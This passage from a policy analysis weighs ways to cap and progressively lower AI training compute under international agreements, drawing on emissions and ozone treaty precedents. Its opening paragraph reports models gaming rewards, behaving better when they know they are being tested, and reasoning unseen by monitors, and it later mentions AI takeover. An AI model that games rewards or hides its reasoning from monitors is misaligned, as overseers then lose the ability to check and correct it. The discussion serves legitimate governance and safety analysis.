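Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, and perhaps to hide ordinary text prediction inside the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because one badly designed reward among thousands can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. This evidence is thin, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed, as Kaplan acknowledges. Kaplan also concedes that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. This makes them harder to monitor, and it is the danger that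 most concerns OpenAI.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would examine unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new frontier model for AI research. This approach would give a fuller picture of the danger than any single number. But most of it depends on judgement and access to finished models, so it would be hard to write into a treaty as a prohibition.

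### Would a loss limit still be worth having?

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, conclude that a simple limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI development. They are at least as worried about gaming as Kaplan is. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that, but to catch subtler tricks they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model further to see whether hidden ability emerged. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, such as when a company has a genuine reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

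Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, a stock of better methods that companies discover but can't yet use. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend. A developer outside the agreement could also get the methods through theft. The limit would still have gained time, and they consider it harmful only if the later jump did more damage than the delay prevented. They think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, even a perfectly enforced loss limit would come too late.

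Larsen and colleagues would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. MIRI's draft tries to do this.

### MIRI's whitelist

MIRI's draft would monitor runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI expects the monitors to use a whitelist that allows only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. The monitors would flag anything newer as a violation of the draft's restrictions on research. In the worked example, this is meant to keep m at 1. If it worked, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be as strict in year ten as in year one, and nobody would have to lower it.

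Inspectors would find a whitelist easier to apply than a multiplier. They could check whether a method is on the list before training starts, without knowing how much compute it saves at a scale nobody has tried. A whitelist would also make loss more useful as a check. MIRI thinks scaling laws might support solid predictions if a halt had effectively stopped progress on algorithms and data. Inspectors could then compare each approved run with the known curve. With the worked example's reference method, a run of 10^23 FLOP should end at a loss of about 2.69. If it ended at 2.60, the developer would have to explain the difference. A cheating developer could deliberately worsen the loss to hide the gain, but would have to do so while monitors were watching the run.

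Many of the best methods are secret, however, so a company could claim that a new method predated the agreement. Each company would probably have to file a sealed record of its methods when the agreement was signed, and let inspectors open it when a dispute arose.

The list would have to cover data too. By Patel and Han's figures, better data alone made training about 1.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, if inspectors froze the algorithms but ignored the data, a fixed cap would still become about five times too loose in four years. MIRI does plan to restrict research on data as well as algorithms. But freezing training text would leave new models without information about recent events, so inspectors would have to distinguish text that adds new facts from text selected or generated to make training more efficient.

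Developers could also get more out of permitted methods by tuning them. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Researchers long thought the older one, SGD, was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found that the gap was very small with the right settings. A company that made the same discovery under an agreement would become more efficient without inventing an algorithm. A whitelist would therefore slow the growth of m without quite stopping it, so the parties should still expect to lower the cap occasionally.

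No monitors would enforce the list below 10^22 FLOP. Besides its gamble on the 10^24 cap, MIRI acknowledges betting that illicit research can't make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence. Large hidden clusters would be an additional danger.

Of these designs, only the whitelist combined with a cap on raw operations could support a binding limit between rival states. Inspectors could check both parts before a dangerous model existed, and a violation of either would be fairly easy to define. But the design would demand a lot of states, which would have to ban a field of research and open their companies' code to foreign inspectors. If they refused, they would have only the cap on raw operations and would need to lower it over time. They could use measurements of effective compute and loss to decide how far. They could also require developers to stop any run whose loss fell below an agreed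 level. A developer who cheated on that rule would still be subject to the cap on operations, so the parties would lose little by adding the rule.

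## Could the cap fall on a schedule fixed in advance?

The simplest way to lower a cap on raw operations is to write all the cuts into the agreement at the start. Governments already do this with greenhouse gases, and two of their schedules have run long enough to learn from.

### What the schedule would contain

A schedule needs more than a yearly factor. The example below uses MIRI's cap and its assumption of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

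| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 10^24 FLOP, counted from the date of the evidence behind it |
| Yearly factor | The cap falls to a third of its value each year |
| Dates | A cut of 8.7 percent on the first of each month |
| End value | 10^22 FLOP, reached after 4.2 years |
| Review | Every year; if the parties can't agree on a change, the cuts continue |
| Runs under way | A run must be within the cap on the day it ends |

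The timing of the cuts matters because methods keep improving between them. Suppose the parties cut once a year and have correctly estimated g as 3. Just after each cut, the cap permits the intended amount of effective compute, but just before the next cut it permits three times as much. With monthly cuts, the excess stays below 10 percent.

Judging each run by the cap on its last day, rather than its first, would prevent a developer from starting a nominal run the day before a cut, doing nearly all the training a year later with better methods, and claiming the old limit. Developers would have to aim at a moving limit, but this adds little difficulty because they can calculate before starting that the cap will fall by 24 percent over a 90-day run. The compute used to train a finished model will soon exceed the falling cap, so the agreement would need to treat that model like one trained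 before the agreement.

The main attraction of a schedule is that the threshold would fall even if the parties disagreed. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, disagreement would leave it where it was. If changes need unanimity, a single state can block a loosening of the schedule, but it can't block the cuts themselves, as it could if each one needed a fresh vote.

A fixed schedule would also let companies and inspectors plan ahead. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) similarly argues that the predictable path of the EU's carbon market gives businesses the confidence to invest. An AI company deciding whether to buy chips would know how large a run it could legally carry out two years from then. Inspectors would know when smaller clusters would start to matter and could hire in time.

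### The EU's yearly factor

The EU Emissions Trading System caps about 40 percent of the EU's emissions, including those from power generation, industry and aviation. Companies need one allowance for each tonne they emit, and the number of new allowances falls every year by a percentage called the linear reduction factor. The factor was 1.7 percent up to 2020 and 2.2 percent from 2021, according to *Q&A*, an explainer by Dwyer (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. It rose to 4.3 percent for 2024 to 2027 and is due to reach 4.4 percent in 2028.

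"Linear" means that the percentage is of a fixed past quantity, so the number of allowances falls by the same amount each year until none are left. A compute cap has to fall by a constant proportion of its current value instead. A linear cut of 4.4 percent of the starting value would barely slow the growth of effective compute in the first year, and one large enough to offset a g of 3 in that year would bring the cap to zero after 18 months.

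The EU raised the factor in 2023 because it had adopted a stricter target. According to the European Parliament, the revision aimed to cut the system's emissions by 62 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. Lawmakers also made two one-time cuts, removing 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026, according to the regulatory information service Better Regulation. Parties to a compute cap could use the same two tools, with one-time cuts for sudden jumps in efficiency and a higher factor for sustained gains.

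In July 2026 the Commission proposed to slow the cap's fall again, to 3.7 percent a year for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent from 2036. It said keeping the current rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate law requires. It was also under heavy political pressure. Dwyer reports that ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, had called the system an "existential risk" to key industries, and that Italy had earlier wanted to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five others asked the Commission not to gut it. Under the proposal, the industrial sites in the system would almost fully decarbonise around 2048 instead of 2039, according to Agence Europe. The campaign group WWF estimates this would allow two billion extra tonnes of emissions.

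The default partly protected the schedule. Opponents of the current factor need a new law to change it, and the Commission's proposal leaves it alone until 2031. But there are other ways to loosen a cap. The Commission also wants to cut the rate at which a reserve absorbs surplus allowances from 24 to 12 percent, and to issue more allowances in return for carbon removals. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that by November negotiators were discussing a leaked compromise with concessions on free allowances and international credits. States could similarly weaken a compute schedule without changing the yearly factor, through generous exceptions or rules about which operations count.

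### The Kigali steps

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs are greenhouse gases used mostly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Each country's limit is a share of its baseline, which is its average HFC use in certain years plus part of an older baseline for HCFCs, the gases that HFCs often replace. The steps below come from *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme's OzonAction.

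| Countries | Baseline | Cuts below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | HFC use in 2011–13, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | HFC use in 2011–13, plus 25% | 5% in 2020, 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | HFC use in 2020–22, plus 65% | Freeze in 2024, 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
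| Ten hot countries, including India, Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | HFC use in 2024–26, plus 65% | Freeze in 2028, 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

The amendment has worked fairly well so far. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review for the amendment's tenth anniversary, counts 173 ratifications among the Protocol's 198 parties. All but one of the developed countries have met their first targets, and worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

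But the baselines were generous. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that 69 of the 84 national plans approved so far set targets for 2029 above the country's average use in 2020–22. It attributes this to the HCFC component of the baseline (EIA 2026). Brazil's proposed plan would cut 10 percent from a baseline of 72.9 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but Brazil used only 43.7 million in 2024, so it could increase its use by half and still meet the target.

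The baseline years for developing countries were also still in the future when negotiators chose them, so a country could raise its limit by using more. EIA reports extraordinary growth in the United Arab Emirates, one of the ten hot countries, which used over 20 percent more in 2024 than India and Brazil combined. EIA does not say that the baseline caused this growth. Still, it would be better for a compute agreement to set a single number than to base each state's cap on its largest recent run.

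Separate timetables are also riskier for compute than for HFCs. HFC emissions add up across countries, so a few slow countries do limited damage. With AI, one dangerous model may be enough to do serious damage, and the highest cap in any country determines how capable the best lawful model can be. The ten hot countries freeze their HFC use four years after other developing countries. If a compute cap fell threefold a year, the same delay would give some states a cap 81 times as high as the others'.

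Both precedents are much slower than a compute cap would need to be. Developed countries have from 2019 to 2036 to cut HFCs to 15 percent of their baselines. A compute cap would have to fall that far in 21 months if g is 3, and in 13 months if g is 6.

### When the schedule's factor is wrong

A more basic advantage of emissions schedules is that they limit the harm itself, or something very close to it. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whatever technology produced it. If engineers find cheaper ways to cut emissions, companies pay less and the cap still holds. Kigali covers many gases that warm the planet by different amounts, but its negotiators were able to write fixed conversion rates into the treaty. One tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of CO2, and one tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800. Compute would need a conversion rate that rises severalfold each year,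 by an amount nobody knows in advance.

The table below shows how much effective compute the example schedule would permit, measured in FLOP at the efficiency of the starting date. The parties intend that amount to stay at 10^24.

| After | Cap | If g is 2 | If g is 3 | If g is 6 | If g is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
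| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

A cap that falls by two-thirds each year keeps permitted effective compute constant only if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, permitted effective compute rises eightfold in three years. If efficiency only doubles each year, methods become 8 times more efficient in three years while the cap falls to 1/27 of its starting value, so the cap ends up about 3.4 times stricter than intended.

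The same arithmetic indicates how long the parties could leave a schedule alone. If it assumes a factor of a, permitted effective compute drifts from the intended level by a factor of E after

T = ln E / |ln(g/a)|

years. Suppose the parties will tolerate a doubling. A schedule that assumes 3 can run for 2.4 years if g is really 4, but for only a year if g is 6 and seven months if g is 10. A schedule that assumes 6 lasts 16 months if g is 10. If g is 3, it becomes twice as strict as intended after a year, which is the easier mistake to correct. Kigali's timetable, by contrast, runs for three decades, and a decision that UNEP publishes alongside it asks for reviews of alternative technologies only every five years.

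The EU can also build a correction into the schedule itself because companies report their emissions, and it has done so in its second carbon market, which covers road transport and buildings. Under an annex to the 2023 directive, reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, the reduction factor changes if average reported emissions for 2024 to 2026 are more than 2 percent above the expected level, unless a difference in accounting explains the gap. Companies don't file a comparable figure for algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of it differ by far more than 2 percent.

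In a carbon market, a surplus of allowances pushes prices down, which is another warning that the cap is too loose, but a compute cap produces no such signal. The companies training better models under the cap would be best placed to notice that it had become too loose, and they would have little reason to say so.

A fixed schedule is therefore reasonable for a year or two, especially if it assumes a g of about 6 instead of 3. After that, the parties need new evidence and a way to act on it, but the cuts already scheduled should continue until they agree on new ones.

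### Training before each cut

Anyone who knows the date of a cut can act before it. The EU began limiting sales of HFCs in 2015. In 2014, bulk imports of fluorinated gases rose by about 90 percent, which the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) attributes largely to stockpiling of HFCs. Imports fell by 40 percent in 2015, according to Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%*. The stockpile may also have weakened the effect of the new limits for a while. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs* reports that it is thought to be why refrigerant prices did not rise as experts had predicted.

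The evidence on trucks is more mixed. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production of heavy trucks in the United States and Canada rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before an American emissions deadline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, estimated that sales were several thousand trucks above normal in each of the months before a stricter standard took effect in 2007, and about as far below normal in each of the months after. But the consultancy ERM (2022) studied four such deadlines and found no effect on manufacturing jobs and too little evidence to conclude that production or sales had surged ahead of them.

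A rush to train would do more lasting damage than a rush to buy, because trained models don't leak away like refrigerant or wear out like trucks. With yearly cuts, developers could reach the most effective compute by finishing a run the day before a cut, when the cap would still be high and methods would have had a full year to improve. At g = 3, a model finished that day could have three times the effective compute of one finished the day after.

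Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that regulators phase in a new standard or give credits for early compliance. Credits would be a bad idea here, because a developer who had saved them up could train a model above the cap. But a compute cap is easy to phase in, because nobody has to redesign an engine when it changes. It could fall by 0.3 percent a day instead of threefold once a year, and then it wouldn't be worth rushing to train a model before any particular day's cut.

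Lowering the cap in small steps doesn't entirely remove the incentive to train early if the cap falls faster than methods improve. If the schedule is set for a g of 6 but g is actually 3, the best model a developer can lawfully train gets worse every month, so developers always have a reason to train now. This drawback of erring on the strict side is tolerable, because developers who hurried would produce more models at the level the parties had already accepted, but none above it.

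## Could a technical body adjust the cap as evidence arrives?

The parties could also have a technical body measure algorithmic progress as it happens, and lower the cap to match. This would avoid relying on a guess of g, the rate of that progress, which is why a preset schedule drifts from its target. It would work only if the body was quick and governments followed its advice.

### From evidence to a new cap

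In a review, developers and inspectors supply data, and experts use it to estimate how much more efficient methods have become. The experts then recommend a new cap, which the parties accept or change. The final cap takes effect after a notice period.

Under MIRI's draft, inspections would produce much of the data needed to adjust the cap. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors the training code, the training data and the expected number of operations, and provide copies of the model on request. The draft's technical body could then test these models to see whether the thresholds needed to change. Scher and colleagues also want it to watch for better ways of using old models, such as new prompting methods, which raise capability without further training. The data would have gaps because states may have reasons to withhold some of it, and because lawful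 runs reveal little about how well a method works at larger scale.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a regular expert panel and a broad set of capability tests. The panel would adjust the cap whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous record. If the record fell from 8 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, the panel might divide the cap by four. The paper leaves the choice of tests to further research and recommends a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

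This rule could lower the cap much faster than progress at the frontier requires, because the new record-holder may have learned from a stronger model's outputs. The cap would then follow the catch-up rate, which Scher put at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The panel could avoid this by excluding distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did in their study of benchmarks.

The panel also shouldn't try to estimate a new yearly rate at every meeting. Suppose it can measure the total efficiency gain since the reference date to within about 15 percent, the error caused by misreading the loss by 0.01. The errors of two independent measurements combine to about 22 percent. If the measurements are three months apart, converting the change to a yearly rate raises that error factor of 1.22 to the fourth power, so a true g of 3 could easily come out as 1.4 or 6.6. Measurements two years apart would give between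 2.7 and 3.3. The panel could therefore correct the cap every quarter for the total gain so far, but it would need a year or two of data to tell whether progress had sped up.

### What delay costs

Permitted effective compute keeps growing until a new cap takes effect. If L is the time from the evidence to the cut, and R is the time between cuts, the cap just before the next cut rests on evidence that is L + R years old. It is then too high by a factor of

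g^(L + R)

| Age of the evidence just before the next cut | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 100 |
| 4 years | 81 | 1,296 | 10,000 |

A review every two years would let permitted effective compute grow ninefold at g = 3 and 36-fold at g = 6, even if the experts and governments acted instantly. A quarterly review would limit the growth to about 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold on the same assumption. In practice, even a very fast international body might need 12 weeks: three to collect data, four to analyse it, one to write a recommendation, two for governments to decide and two of notice. Adding that delay to the three months between reviews puts quarterly reviews in the six-month row.

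Giving developers more notice lengthens the delay. A company starting a 90-day run under a schedule knows what the cap will be when it finishes, but under a review it might learn halfway through that its run had become illegal. The parties could announce each cut 90 days ahead, but this would loosen the cap by a further factor of 1.3 at g = 3, or 1.8 at g = 10.

The panel can recover most of this loss by forecasting progress. If its evidence will be six months old before the next cut, it can set the cap for how efficient it expects methods to be by then. The only remaining error is the error in that six-month forecast. If the panel assumes a g of 6 and the true value is 10, the cap ends up 1.3 times too high, compared with 3.2 times without a forecast.

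### How the Montreal Protocol sped up

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a review that tightens a limit. As signed in 1987, it required the parties to halve their use of CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998–99. By 1992 they had agreed to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996.

*Article 6* of the Protocol requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The panels have a year to report. According to *Assessment Panels*, a history of the system, UNEP began the process in 1988 with four panels, covering science, environmental effects, technology and economics. A working group of the parties then combined the four reports and drafted recommendations, under terms of reference that UNEP publishes. The panels advised the governments,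 which made the decisions.

Governments can change the Montreal Protocol in two ways. An amendment changes the treaty itself and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in substances the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without ratification. Under the original *Article 2*, in the text UNEP publishes, the parties must first seek consensus on adjustments. If that fails, they can adopt one by a two-thirds majority that accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties used adjustments to bring the CFC deadlines forward twice, as UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) and UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) record.

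| Agreed in | Limit on CFC consumption, as a share of 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 except for essential uses |

The London decision also required the parties to review the timetable in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". They therefore arrived in Copenhagen with a mandate to tighten the schedule. Miotti and Wasil's draft AI treaty contains a much weaker duty, which is to meet and discuss a threshold.

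The parties also adopted an amendment at the London meeting, and it took much longer to take effect than the adjustments. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting, as Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office recorded in *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). If a cut to a compute cap were delayed as long as the adjustments, it would be too weak by a factor of about 2 on the day it took effect at g = 3, or 3.4 at g = 6. If it were delayed as long as the amendment, the factors would be about 10 and 44.

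Even the fast route is slow for AI. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after the official notice of it. Those steps take at least a year, and the experts' work, which has also grown, adds to that. According to a timetable from NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, the scientists behind the current ozone assessment circulated a discussion paper in 2024 and are due to submit their report on 31 December 2026. At g = 3, a compute cap left unchanged for two years would become nine times too loose.

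A compute agreement could use the same legal device with shorter periods. The economics would be harder to reproduce, because AI companies have no substitute to sell for a more capable model. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, which made a faster phase-out cheaper and meant that some companies stood to gain from it.

It would also be hard to persuade the United States or China to accept a cut that other states had voted through. The Montreal Protocol's 1987 rule weighted votes by consumption, which protected the largest users. The parties later replaced this rule, and *Article 2* now requires a majority of developing countries and a majority of other countries. If a compute agreement weighted votes by computing power, a state with more than half the world's AI chips could block any cut on its own.

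### When ministers ignore the advice

Fisheries are a less encouraging precedent. European Union ministers set a catch limit for each major fish stock, usually every year, after scientists advise them on how much fishing it can bear. *Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary and colleagues, 2011) compared the limits with the advice for 11 stocks between 1987 and 2011. Ministers set the limit above the advice in 68 percent of decisions, and limits averaged 33 percent above the recommended level. The paper found no evidence that a 2002 reform of fisheries policy had improved matters. Its simulations suggested that exceeding the advice in this way greatly increases the risk that a stock collapses within 40 years.

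Setting a compute cap a third too high would do little harm once, but the excess could accumulate. At g = 3, the experts would advise cutting the cap to 76 percent of its value each quarter. If governments always chose a number 33 percent higher than that, each cap would be about 101 percent of the previous one, so the cap would never fall. Experts can guard against this by recommending an absolute number of FLOP, calculated from the total efficiency gain since the reference date, instead of a percentage cut from the current cap. Earlier excesses would then not carry over into new recommendations, and if governments still exceeded each one by a third, the cap would stay about a third too high.

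Each fisheries minister answers to a national fleet that gains from a bigger catch this year, while all the countries share the losses from a smaller stock later. Governments that host AI companies would face a similar incentive. Under a quarterly compute review, ministers would also have to accept unwelcome numbers often, as they do in the fisheries system. The Montreal parties had to agree on stricter CFC limits only twice in five years, and each time the new limits applied without another vote.

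### Revising the thresholds in AI law

Some governments have already given officials the power to revise compute thresholds, though these thresholds only impose duties. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this as a useful model because it doesn't need full approval from the European Parliament. The Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware among the reasons for a change.

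There has been pressure to raise the European threshold, as in the recommendation Ansari cites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft estimates that about 30 models had crossed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and regulators with limited staff may reasonably want to concentrate on fewer. But raising the threshold also exempts models that better methods have made more capable than those it originally covered.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend any changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. One of those definitions sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. Less than a month before the first recommendations are due, Kaplan disclosed that some of the most advanced models of 2026 had used less compute than that, which is a strong argument for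 lowering the threshold.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes this as the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, and argues that any such threshold needs a way to be updated. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. A power to update a threshold is of little use if the next government can easily abolish the whole rule.

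Political pressure has mostly been to raise or remove these thresholds, while calls to lower them have come mainly from researchers and campaigners. A cap would probably attract stronger opposition, because it would ban companies from training models above it.

### Who decides in MIRI's draft

Under MIRI's draft, a Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the compute thresholds. Its Director-General answers to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council appoints the Director-General for four years and can dismiss them. Either state can veto a proposed change to the thresholds.

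The Director-General can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Approval requires consensus, so either state can end an emergency cut by withholding its agreement.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. Consensus does protect against attempts to raise the cap, but a fixed FLOP cap also loosens as algorithms improve, and the same rule lets one state block a correction. Suppose researchers make an algorithmic advance as important as the Transformer, which by one estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and the Director-General cuts the cap by the same factor that week. If one of the two states refuses to approve the cut, the cap returns to its previous level a month later, although the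 new method remains available.

For ordinary changes, the draft is less clear about what happens if the council does nothing. One article has the technical body propose changes, while another lets it make them, subject to a veto. MIRI describes the body as updating the thresholds itself. On that reading, an ordinary cut would stand unless a state objected, while an urgent one would lapse unless both states agreed. It would make more sense for both kinds of cut to stand by default.

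The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say conferences may need to be more frequent. Conferences suit questions about the agreement as a whole, but they are far too slow for adjusting the cap. Even at g = 3, the cap would become 27 times too loose between conferences.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similar but has no veto. It would create a council of 15, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties to the treaty. If the council can't reach consensus on a threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could lower the cap over the objections of both the United States and China. This rule would be much more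 likely to produce cuts, but the two states that matter most would be much less likely to join.

### Cuts that happen unless the parties stop them

In the original Montreal Protocol, negotiators made the cut of CFCs to 50 percent apply by default, "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Cancelling it would have taken two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption. The consumption threshold for a faster cut was only half, which made the cut easier to strengthen than to cancel. The parties never cancelled it, and in 1990 they replaced it with a stricter timetable.

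A compute agreement could combine a schedule with reviews in the same way. For example, the cap could fall by 14 percent a month, which offsets a g of 6. Each quarter, the technical body would measure the total efficiency gain and correct the cap. Without asking the parties, it could set monthly cuts of about 9 to 17 percent, the range suited to a g between 3 and 10. It could also make a larger one-time cut after a sudden breakthrough, and that cut would stand until both states voted to reverse it. Monthly cuts smaller than about 9 percent, or an increase in the cap beyond a routine correction, would need the body's recommendation and the consent of both states.

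The next table compares this hybrid with each of its two parts used alone. It shows permitted effective compute after three years, as a multiple of what the parties intended. The schedule assumes a g of 6. For simplicity, the hybrid also always assumes a g of 6 between corrections. In the two designs with reviews, reviews happen quarterly and take three months, and the figures are for the moment just before the next correction. In a deadlock, the technical body can't change anything.

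| Design | g = 3, reviews work | g = 3, deadlock | g = 10, reviews work | g = 10, deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Reviews only | 1.7 | 27 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| Hybrid | 0.7 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The hybrid stays closer to the intended level than either of the other designs when the reviews work, and does no worse than the schedule when they fail. Relying on reviews alone is risky because the cap freezes if they fail, and the fisheries record suggests that governments often disregard inconvenient advice even when the system is working.

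The hybrid's main drawback is in the deadlock column for g = 3, where the cap ends up eight times stricter than the parties intended. A state whose companies had fallen behind might welcome that and refuse to relax the cap. The range of 3 to 10 gives some protection, since the technical body could slow the cuts without a vote, but only if neither state could block this. Both states would therefore have to give up the veto over routine corrections that MIRI's draft lets them keep.

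States may find it easier to let a technical body adjust the cap if the agreement fixes the range of quarterly cuts in advance, because each state would know the most the body could do in a normal quarter. The cap would fall by between 24 and 44 percent a quarter. The power to make larger cuts after a breakthrough would be harder to negotiate. If the states refused to grant it, they could keep MIRI's 30-day limit for those cuts alone, and the default cuts would continue whatever they decided.

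## Could the limit tighten on something other than the size of a training run?

A cap on the size of training runs leaves companies free to use the rest of their chips to search for better methods, which then weaken the cap. Some researchers who want to slow AI would therefore limit how much compute goes into that search or which AI models may take part in it. Another plan would let total compute grow but hold back the methods.

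### Less compute for research

AI companies divide their chips between serving customers, safety research and capabilities research, which means anything that makes models more capable, from experiments to full training runs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed reserving at least 70 percent for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Lifland and colleagues wrote the proposal for American law but also consider it promising for an international agreement.

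Outside auditors would check the shares. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent, and few would want to publish work that helps their rivals, so the auditors wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research. The government would also measure the capabilities of the best models, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. Disputes about the index would therefore also be about the shares.

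The group's November version caps capabilities research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that devotes 66 percent of its compute to capabilities, including 2 percent used to serve customers whose conversations go back into training. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, a runaway period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement or the group's own Plan A.

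The one-year figure is rough because any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much compute goes into research today, how strongly progress depends on it, and how close the intelligence explosion would otherwise be. Reducing research's share of compute from 66 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, if the company's total compute stays constant. Under that same condition, the table below shows how far off the explosion would have to be for the cut to delay it by exactly a year.

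| How progress depends on research compute | Progress slows by a factor of | Time to the explosion without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute^0.45, with research labour unchanged | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Five times faster with ten times the compute | 2.8 | 7 months |
| In direct proportion | 4.4 | 3.5 months |

The exponent in the first row comes from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), which uses a formula where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The exponent in the second row is the AI Futures Project's estimate for an intelligence explosion, as reported in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, and it may not hold for research today. The third row applies if AI systems do nearly all the research. They run on the same restricted chips, so labour would fall along with compute. If the explosion is further off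 than the table shows, the same cap would delay it by more than a year.

Tadepalli also offers a reason to expect restricting research compute to have a large effect. A company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that accounting for this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's figure of 80 percent to below half. If so, restricting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure implies. But the argument assumes that Anthropic did what it had an incentive to do.

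### Why a fixed share loosens

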